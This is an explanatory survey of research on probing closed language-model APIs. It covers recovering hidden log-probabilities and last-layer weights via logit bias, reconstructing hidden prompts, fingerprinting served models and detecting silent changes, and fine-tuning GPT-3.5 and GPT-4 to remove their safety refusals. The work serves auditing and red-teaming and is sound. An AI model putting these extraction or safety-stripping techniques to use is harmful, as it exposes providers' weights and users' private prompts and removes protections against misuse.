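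At four tokens per call, recovering the full distribution takes 25,000 calls. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea and compared it with recovering five tokens per call without a reference token. The four-token version, which includes a reference token, matched the true logits to 23 bits on average, compared with only 11.5 bits for the five-token version. Despite recovering more tokens per call, the five-token version also needed more calls in total, because the researchers had to repeat some of them with a different bias.

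OpenAI's API also sometimes returned different log-probabilities for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They could tell the copies apart by leaving two tokens unbiased. The gap between those tokens' log-probabilities differed from copy to copy, and biasing other tokens couldn't change it. This left room for only three biased tokens per call. With four copies answering at random, one full distribution would take about 133,000 calls.

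Carlini and colleagues got more data from each API call by making the model repeat one token. They gave that token a bias so large that the model always chose it, and gave four others a smaller bias, enough to keep them in the top five. The API returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens at every position. Each repetition lengthened the text the model was continuing, so a ten-token reply gave the values of the four other tokens after ten different prompts. The API's "echo" option would once have allowed something similar more directly, but OpenAI had already stopped offering it together with log-probabilities.

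*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had presented the idea of recovering hidden probabilities with logit bias a few months earlier, for a different purpose. The researchers wanted to reconstruct prompts that a user can't see, such as the instructions a company places before a customer's message. They trained a second model to infer a prompt from the full next-token distribution it produced. With complete access to the probabilities of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they recovered 27% of prompts word for word.

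This was possible because the distribution contains information about much earlier text, mostly in the probabilities of tokens that the model is very unlikely to choose. When Morris and colleagues replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the exact probabilities still differed many words later, even where the most likely tokens had hardly changed. A list of the top five tokens would leave out most of that information.

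### Why many distributions reveal the last layer

A full distribution describes how a model continues one prompt. To learn about the model itself, researchers compared the distributions for many prompts, since the same output projection matrix produces all of them.

For each prompt, the model multiplies this matrix by a much shorter internal vector. In an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, a token's logit is the first number in its row times the first number in the internal vector, plus the second number in its row times the second number in the vector.

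| Token | Row of the matrix | Logit for prompt 1, vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider who saw only the three columns of logits would notice that the third is twice the first plus the second. The logits for any other prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, since every possible internal vector here is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). This model's four logits therefore vary in only two independent ways, out of a possible four.

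The number of independent columns in a table like this is its rank. In general, if a researcher collects the logits for $n$ prompts in a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$, then

$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(\mathbf{Q}) \le h,$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is the output projection matrix, the columns of $\mathbf{H}$ are the internal vectors, and $h$ is the hidden dimension. As long as the prompts are varied enough, the rank equals $h$. The researcher can therefore keep adding prompts until new ones stop raising the rank, and read off the hidden dimension. This limit on a model's outputs is known as the softmax bottleneck, a term from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which treated it as a weakness that made language models less expressive. Carlini, Finlayson and their colleagues turned it into a measuring tool.

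In the toy model, the bottleneck also makes some outputs predictable. Token C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so anyone who knows these rules can measure two logits and calculate the other two. Finlayson and colleagues applied this to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. After collecting 4,096 full distributions, a researcher could obtain each further one with about 800 calls instead of 20,000 or more. The researcher could also publish the collected distributions so that others wouldn't have to pay for them.

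Another consequence is that some tokens may never be the most likely. Whatever the prompt, token A's logit is exactly halfway between B's and D's, so at least one of those two is at least as high as A's. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that researchers could find such tokens from a model's outputs alone, although finding them had seemed to require the weights.

A real API introduces two complications. The first is that it returns log-probabilities instead of the logits shown in the table. Log-probabilities are lower than logits by an amount that is the same for every token but differs from prompt to prompt. For prompt 1, the first column becomes −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44. If the researcher adds twice this column to the second, the result differs from the third by 2.28 for every token. The changing offset adds a new direction of variation, which raises the rank from two to three.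 *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives the general rule that log-probabilities can have a rank one higher than the hidden dimension.

To correct for this, Finlayson and colleagues subtract the average log-probability from each entry:

$$\mathrm{clr}(p)_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{v}\sum_{j=1}^{v} \log p_j,$$

where $v$ is the size of the vocabulary. For prompt 1 the average is −1.94, and the entries become −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Centring the original logits, whose average is 1.5, gives exactly the same numbers. The third column is again twice the first plus the second, and the rank is two. Only the average logit is lost. (By exploiting rounding in computer arithmetic, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered even this missing value for several open-weight models.)

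Rounding also complicates the search for the rank. Because the values are slightly off, no column is an exact combination of earlier ones, and a naive count would treat every column as independent. Researchers use singular values instead. A singular value decomposition finds the direction in which a set of vectors extends furthest, then the next furthest, with each direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Each singular value measures the extent in one direction. For the toy table of logits, the singular values are 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Rounding errors would turn the 0 into a small number, but there would still be a steep drop after the second value, and the number of values before the drop is the hidden dimension.

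Carlini and colleagues checked this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each new prompt added another sizeable singular value until there were 2,048 prompts, after which the number stopped growing. Of their estimates for six open-weight models, five were exact or off by one. For the smallest GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because about a dozen of the model's dimensions varied so little that they disappeared at its normal precision. Reducing the precision of a LLaMA model's weights to 8 or even 4 bits did not meaningfully change the result.

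Finding the hidden dimension takes far fewer API calls than recovering the matrix. A researcher who wants only the dimension needs to query slightly more tokens than there are dimensions, because a few thousand rows of the table have the same rank as all 100,000. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and four tokens per call, this takes about 4.2 million calls, compared with about 102 million for the whole matrix.

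### What Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had noticed the underlying weakness in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it affected the APIs of commercial language models. OpenAI gave them permission to try the method on five of its models. The table shows what they found and what each measurement cost.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the whole matrix | Error in the matrix |
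|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. Carlini and colleagues published the dimensions of the first three models, which OpenAI had never confirmed before, because it had retired those models by then. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also chose not to extract the matrices of the three newer models, to protect the weights, and deleted the data they had collected.

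The error is the root mean square difference between the recovered and true entries, after aligning the two matrices as closely as possible. Carlini and colleagues found a difference of about 0.02 between a randomly initialised matrix and real weights. That comparison used open-weight models, but it suggests that the errors for ada and babbage were some 30 to 40 times smaller than a random guess would produce.

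Carlini and colleagues also used the outputs of ada and babbage to infer how these models rescale the internal vector just before the last layer. Most language models do this, commonly with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one direction of variation, although an added constant usually hides the loss. The researchers subtracted the average output over all prompts to cancel that constant, and found that the rank fell by one. LayerNorm should produce this drop, whereas RMSNorm would have left the rank unchanged. They couldn't repeat the test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data.

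These models were old and small even in 2024, and knowing their last layers had no obvious practical use, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. The result mattered because it gave outsiders exact facts about deployed closed models. OpenAI had declined to state even the size of GPT-4 in its technical report, and earlier attempts to infer the sizes of its other models had relied on comparing benchmark scores. At the estimated price, an ordinary research project could also have afforded to extract the matrix of GPT-3.5, a larger model.

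### Why the matrix has an unknown transformation in it

To get from the collected outputs to the matrix, a researcher uses the singular value decomposition again. It splits $\mathbf{Q}$ into three factors, $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$, and the product of the first two, cut down to $h$ columns, is

$$\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{G},$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is an unknown matrix with $h$ rows and $h$ columns. The recovered matrix is therefore the true one with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

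More data can't remove this uncertainty entirely. Suppose the toy model's designer doubled the first number in every row of the matrix and halved the first number in every internal vector. Token D's row would become (4, −1), the vector for prompt 1 would become (0.5, 2), and D's logit would still be 0. Every other logit would stay the same too, so the two models would give identical answers to every query. The same holds for any reversible mixing of the columns, provided that the earlier layers undo it:

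$$\mathbf{W}\,g_\theta(p) = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{S})\,(\mathbf{S}^{-1}g_\theta(p)).$$

To compare their recovered matrix with the true weights, Carlini and colleagues therefore had to find the mixing of columns that brought the two closest together, and then measure the error. This requires the true matrix. An outsider without it can tell, for instance, whether one token's row is the sum of two others, because that relation survives any mixing of the columns, but can't tell the numbers in any row.

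In principle, a researcher can reduce the uncertainty to an unknown rotation by fitting an ellipsoid to the outputs. LayerNorm and RMSNorm place the internal vectors on a sphere (before some final scaling, which can be counted as part of the matrix), and the matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape therefore shows how the matrix stretches space. Carlini and colleagues got this to work on Pythia-14M, a very small open-weight model, but found that it required too much computation for large models, because the computing time can grow with the sixth power of the hidden dimension.

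*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) likewise concludes that recovering the ellipsoid of a sufficiently large model is infeasible with known methods. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) puts the number of API queries needed at roughly the cube of the hidden dimension. That would be about a billion queries for ada and about 69 billion for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Both papers present this difficulty as useful, because an ellipsoid that is hard to fake can help identify which model produced an output.

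### The hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full distributions from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo. They had already checked the method on Pythia models with hidden dimensions between 512 and 1,024, where the singular values dropped exactly at the model's hidden dimension. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650.

They nevertheless estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096. They argued that designers traditionally choose powers of two, and that 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured value. They also reasoned that errors in the data could only raise the measurement. A corrupted distribution doesn't fit the pattern of the others, so it adds one to the measured dimension, and about 500 of them would make a model with 4,096 dimensions appear to have 4,600.

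The argument about errors is sound, but it gives only an upper limit. The argument from powers of two is weaker, because other models have hidden dimensions that aren't powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536), the largest GPT-2 model (1,600) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). A hidden dimension of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measured drop without any corrupted data. Carlini and colleagues knew the hidden dimension of two slightly different versions of the model but agreed not to publish it, so outsiders can't use it to settle the question. The result is best read as an upper limit of about 4,650, with 4,096 as a plausible guess.

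Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are around that size. This inference is even looser, because the number of parameters depends on how many layers a model has as well as on its hidden dimension, or width. The total could also have been much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo was a mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

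### What stayed out of reach

Neither group obtained any layer before the last one. The method depends on the last layer being linear, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the internal vector's entries. Earlier layers contain non-linear steps, such as setting some values to zero, and after even one such step, outputs no longer combine as simply as in the toy table. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) later found a related pattern in the logits over whole sequences of tokens, but this pattern describes a model's behaviour and doesn't recover its weights.

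Neither group got a working copy of a model. The output projection matrix converts an internal vector into logits, but computing that vector for a new prompt requires the earlier layers, so the matrix alone can't generate text.

They could, however, calculate the final internal vector for any prompt they had already sent to the API, subject to the same unknown mixing. This could have been of some use in interpretability research, where researchers often train a simple classifier on a model's internal vectors to find out whether they encode, say, that a statement is false. If the classifier uses only weighted sums of the entries, it works equally well on the mixed version, because different weights can compensate for the mixing. In principle, a researcher could have run this test on the last internal vector of a closed model with several hundred calls per prompt. They still couldn't have looked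 at earlier layers or changed the vector to see what happened.

### Doing without log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues also tested more restrictive API designs, including one that returned only the top token's log-probability and permitted only a bias of −1. This is still enough to estimate the probability of a token that never appears in the output. Lowering a hidden token's probability raises the probability of all the others, including the top token. If the top token has a probability of 50% and the hidden one 10%, a bias of −1 on the hidden token raises the top token to 53.4%, and the researcher can calculate the hidden token's original probability from that increase. For very unlikely tokens the increase is so small that it gets lost in rounding, and the method averaged only about 6 bits of precision.

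Researchers could recover the full distribution without log-probabilities if the API accepted a logit bias. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so they could try different biases on another token until they found the smallest one that made the model switch to it. That bias equals the gap between the two logits. Both Morris et al. and Carlini et al. described this approach. It takes many more calls than methods that use log-probabilities, because each call reveals only the top token. Morris et al. put the number of calls at the vocabulary size times the bits of precision, and Finlayson et al. calculated that one full distribution from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 800,000.

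Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of calls needed without log-probabilities to 3.7 per logit by changing the biases of many tokens at once. The method with four tokens and a reference, which uses log-probabilities, needs 0.25. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 370,000 calls instead of 25,000, so removing log-probabilities made recovery take about fifteen times as many calls but did not prevent it. They also calculated that any method without log-probabilities would need at least about half as many calls as theirs. Removing logit bias had a stronger effect, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full distributions without it.

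API access in 2026 is more restricted than either group's experiments assumed. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits and return at most the log-probability of the token the model wrote. Ellis and colleagues showed that even these log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's width. They sent prompts of meaningless characters, which make the next token very unpredictable, and sampled enough replies that the same few thousand tokens appeared after every prompt. They could then examine the singular values of the resulting table of log-probabilities, much as before.

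The results were far less precise. Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for only four. The method also needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000, while finding ada's dimension exactly cost $1. The method still requires one log-probability per token, so it can't be used on OpenAI's newest models, which return none.

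## Identifying a served model and detecting changes to it

A customer who pays for a particular model can't directly check that the provider is running it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can save money by quantising it, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers, or by quietly serving a smaller model. Closed models change too, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Unannounced changes can make a researcher's experiment impossible to repeat.

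### The last layer as a signature

A model's output projection matrix restricts which outputs it can produce, so those outputs can identify the model. In the four-token toy model, the log-probability of token D is always twice that of A minus that of B. The log-probabilities for prompt 1 (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44) fit this rule. The values −2.00, −1.50, −0.70 and −1.93 form a valid distribution, but the rule would require −2.50 for D, so they must come from a different model. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 has about 96,000 such rules, and another model is very unlikely to satisfy all of them by chance.

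Finlayson and colleagues call the set of outputs a model can produce its image, and use it as a signature. To check whether a new output fits a model's signature, they measure its distance from the closest combination of outputs already collected from that model. The check doesn't require knowing the prompt. They tested it on Pythia, whose developers released many intermediate versions from its training. An output from the 70-million-parameter model after 120,000 training steps fitted the signature of that version only, and not those of the versions just before and after it or of any similar model.

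Some updates change the last layer and others don't, so the signature can also help show what kind of update a provider has made:

| What an outsider observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same outputs, same signature | No update |
| Different outputs, same signature | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| A signature that differs by a simple (low-rank) correction | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds such corrections to the weights |
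| An entirely different signature | Full fine-tuning, or another model |

The LoRA row is still theoretical, because Finlayson and colleagues did not give an efficient way to find the correction and left that to future work. A LoRA update confined to earlier layers would also leave the signature unchanged.

"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" argues that providers should treat model signatures as a feature of their APIs. Customers could use them to detect unannounced updates. Auditors could use them to catch a company that sells access to an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model's identity. The paper sees little risk for developers, since a competitor can't rebuild a model from its hidden dimension. It estimates that collecting the signature of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would have cost about $500, or $2,700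 if requests were sent at random to four slightly different copies. The main weakness is that a dishonest company could change the signature by fine-tuning the model slightly. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the company isn't using the model, although a match is good evidence of where an output came from.

Anyone who has collected a model's linear signature can also fake a match by making up log-probabilities that obey the same rules. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes checking the ellipsoid on which a model's outputs lie. The researchers altered outputs from open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, to give them other models' linear signatures, and the ellipsoid still identified the true source. It also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it. Collecting enough outputs to forge the ellipsoid of gpt-3.5-turbo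 would cost about $150,000, not including the computation.

A developer could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could help settle a dispute over whether the model had produced a harmful reply. Someone could still splice genuine outputs together into a reply the model never gave, so the third party would need other checks. The scheme also requires the provider to return log-probabilities.

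A short list of top tokens is probably not enough for either kind of signature. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output projection matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The bottleneck therefore barely restricts the 5 or 20 values an API might return. This doesn't undermine signatures based on full distributions, because they depend on how the probabilities of thousands of mostly unlikely tokens vary together.

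### Reading the number format

A list of 20 log-probabilities can reveal something about how a provider runs a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) use one to infer the number format of the logits. Near 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 65,536 possible values, and about 0.0000001 apart in FP32, a 32-bit format. If a model produces its logits in BF16, they can take only the more widely spaced values.

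The API's output hides this grid, because the constant $w$ that separates logits from log-probabilities is itself an FP32 number:

$$\log p_i = z_i - w, \qquad w = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The subtraction moves all the values off the grid by the same amount, so adding the right constant moves them all back. In one of the researchers' examples, the constant is about 3.137399:

| Token | Log-probability from the API | After adding the constant |
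|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| "I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| "You" | −3.793649 | −0.65625 |
| "It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 (after rounding) |

All four results are values that BF16 can represent exactly.

An outsider can search for the unknown constant $w$. If the logits are in BF16, the first one must be one of 65,536 values, so there are at most 65,536 candidates for $w$. Zhang and colleagues add each candidate to the other 19 log-probabilities and discard it unless every sum is within 0.00001 of a BF16 value, a tolerance that allows for rounding errors. If a candidate survives, they conclude that the logits were in BF16. The whole search takes milliseconds. They test the coarsest formats first, starting with two 8-bit ones, and report FP32 if nothing coarser fits.

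The chance of a false match is usually tiny. A BF16 value has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting an 8-bit format, so the chance that 20 values all fit is about 1 in $10^{30}$. False matches are more likely when two formats have similar precision, or when the logits are large, because larger floating-point values are spaced further apart. In a test with known formats, the method mistook one 8-bit format for the other on 11% of prompts.

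Zhang and colleagues then sent 100 prompts to each of ten closed models:

| Format detected | Models | Prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, both Gemini 2.0 models (Flash and Flash-Lite) | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

The BF16 results are more reliable than the FP32 ones because the method reports FP32 whenever no other format fits. It would also report FP32 for an unusual format, or for BF16 logits that the provider had rescaled in FP32 before the softmax. The apparent switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore reflect a change in either the format or the rescaling. The results also apply only to the logits, since a provider can use different formats elsewhere in the model. Zhang and colleagues could not verify the findings independently. A provider could block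 the method completely by adding a little random noise to its log-probabilities.

### Detecting changes from one token

Many customers only want to know whether a model has changed since last week. They can resend a prompt and compare the log-probabilities, but these also vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing at the same time.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this variation by averaging. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output with its top log-probabilities, and repeat this several times. Later they do the same again and compare the two averages for each token:

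$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens that appeared in the lists, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the earlier and later average log-probabilities of token $i$. A permutation test checks whether $S$ is too large to be noise. It pools the earlier and later responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates $S$ each time. If random splits rarely produce a value as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

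They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. Some had been fine-tuned for a single step, while others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The table compares log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text. Its request counts include both the earlier and the later sample, and the annual cost is for one request per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

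| Method | Requests per test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 20 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 2,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 500 | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. One alert probably reflected only a change in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

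### Tests that need only text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that works on any API that returns text. The researcher collects replies from the API and from a reference, such as the original weights running on their own computer, then counts the positions at which pairs of replies to the same prompt have the same token. If the API serves the reference model, its replies should match the reference replies about as often as replies from the same source match each other. Fewer matches between the two sources suggest a different model.

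Gao and colleagues set the test's false-alarm rate at 5%. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. The test was much weaker against 16-bit versions, which differ little from the originals. It detected most substitutions of one model for another every time, but only about three-quarters of those between similar Llama models. These results are compatible with the low score in the comparison above, because that benchmark included much smaller changes, down to a single step of fine-tuning.

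In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A failure shows that the output differs, but not why, or whether the replies are worse.

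Closed models lack an independent reference because outsiders can't run the original weights. A researcher can compare a developer's endpoint only with its own past behaviour, but can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer official models, with the official models themselves. It reports that replies from one service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed statistically from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. It also warns that passing the statistical test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the researchers sampled.

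A provider could exploit this limitation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute a cheaper model for only a random share of requests, or that recognise benchmark questions and send those to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes such mixed traffic in its tests of 16 models and estimates what share of requests went to a substitute. A provider could also evade log-probability tracking by storing its old response to "x" and continuing to return it.

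Text-only tests have become much cheaper. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which two tokens tie for first place, so the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one token appears. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are common in practice, partly because logits have limited precision. In BF16, for example, logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so two close logits can easily round to the same value.

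Chauvin and colleagues find ties by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different first tokens. They then sample each tied prompt 50 times as a reference and three times at each later check. Three samples from an unchanged two-way tie show only one token a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would cause many false alarms. Ten samples would reduce this to 0.2%, but they got better results for the same money by averaging over several prompts. With five prompts, their method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67, even when they ran it at temperature 0.

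They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with an entirely different model. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the results are weaker evidence about the most expensive closed models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Closed models that hide their reasoning present the same problem.

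### The cost to privacy

The log-probabilities that help outsiders audit a provider can also expose prompts that customers want to keep private. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered 51% of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, up from 23% with the best earlier method. On programming prompts from a different dataset, the rate rose from 17% to 60%. For Llama 3 Instruct, they recovered about 33% of prompts similar to the training examples but only 5% of those from a dataset of conversations with an assistant. All the targets were open-weight models, and the method needs log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at each step, far more than a top-20 list provides. The results show what an API with full log-probabilities could expose, but the method's success rate against closed models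 remains untested in this work.

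## Fine-tuning closed models to test whether safety training lasts

A fine-tuning API lets researchers change a closed model as well as examine it. In 2023, several groups used OpenAI's to test how well safety training lasts when a model is fine-tuned further. Developers train models, often with RLHF and example refusals, to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and similar harms. A customer's fine-tuning then changes the weights again. If it weakens the refusals, researchers call it harmful fine-tuning, even if the customer didn't intend that effect.

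The best-known results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as OpenAI served them in late 2023. OpenAI has changed its safeguards since then, and a June 2025 test of GPT-4o-mini produced quite different results.

### The shared experiment

Researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and record how often it complies. They fine-tune it through the API, send the new version the same requests, and compare the results. The training data should not include these requests, because the researchers want to know whether the model's behaviour has changed in general.

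The comparison needs controls. A system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message, can make a model more or less cautious, so Qi, Zeng and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Fine-tuning might also damage the model's other abilities, so some researchers retest the model on ordinary benchmarks. Some also train an open-weight model on the same data because they can control every step of its training.

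As Qi and colleagues write it, supervised fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, and $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired reply in example $i$. The sum covers only the customer's examples. No term in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse other requests, so only an experiment can show whether it does.

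Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge each reply. They gave it the usage policy, the request, the reply and a marking guide, and it returned a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. They report the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of replies that score 5. Two models with the same average can have different rates. If half of a model's replies score 1 and half score 5, its average is 3 and its rate is 50%. A model whose replies all score 3 also averages 3, but its rate is 0%.

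Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that the model fulfils}}{\text{harmful requests sent}}$$

Researchers use this name even when the training data is ordinary and nobody is attacking the model. The judge may be a person, a general model such as GPT-4, or a smaller model trained for the task. Judges can disagree about the same reply, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable.

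### Ten examples and GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat on their own hardware. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. Some training runs used 10, 50 or 100 explicitly harmful examples. Others used Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, to imitate a customer with no harmful intent. The table gives the harmfulness rates.

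| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

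After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 293 of the 330 requests, up from 6. Its average harmfulness score rose from 1.13 to 4.75. The training cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same ten examples updated its weights only five times. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training had changed the models only superficially, since developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach them to refuse.

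Fine-tuning on ordinary data does less damage but affects more people. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to about 105 requests, up from 18. A company that fine-tuned the model to tutor schoolchildren, an example from the paper, could have weakened its refusals without noticing, because neither its data nor its tutoring tests would have revealed the problem.

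Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns new material, or training that rewards helpful answers may conflict with training that rewards refusals. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety declined most, perhaps because the developers' safety data covered them less well.

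The researchers could set the learning rate and batch size when fine-tuning Llama 2, and higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to its safety training. OpenAI let them choose only the number of passes through the data, and may have used more aggressive settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap between 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama 2 is therefore poor evidence that the closed model's safety training was weaker.

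### GPT-4

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, kept its safety training no better than less capable models had. They worked with OpenAI as part of a red-teaming effort, in which outsiders look for weaknesses before others exploit them. GPT-4 complied with 4 of 59 harmful requests (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples.

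Here one researcher generated the replies and another labelled them without knowing which model had written each. They counted a reply as harmful if it answered the request, even if it also discouraged the user, a looser standard than a score of 5 from Qi and colleagues' judge. The original model's four harmful replies were mild: tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails for payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Zhan and colleagues considered three of these ambiguous under OpenAI's rules.

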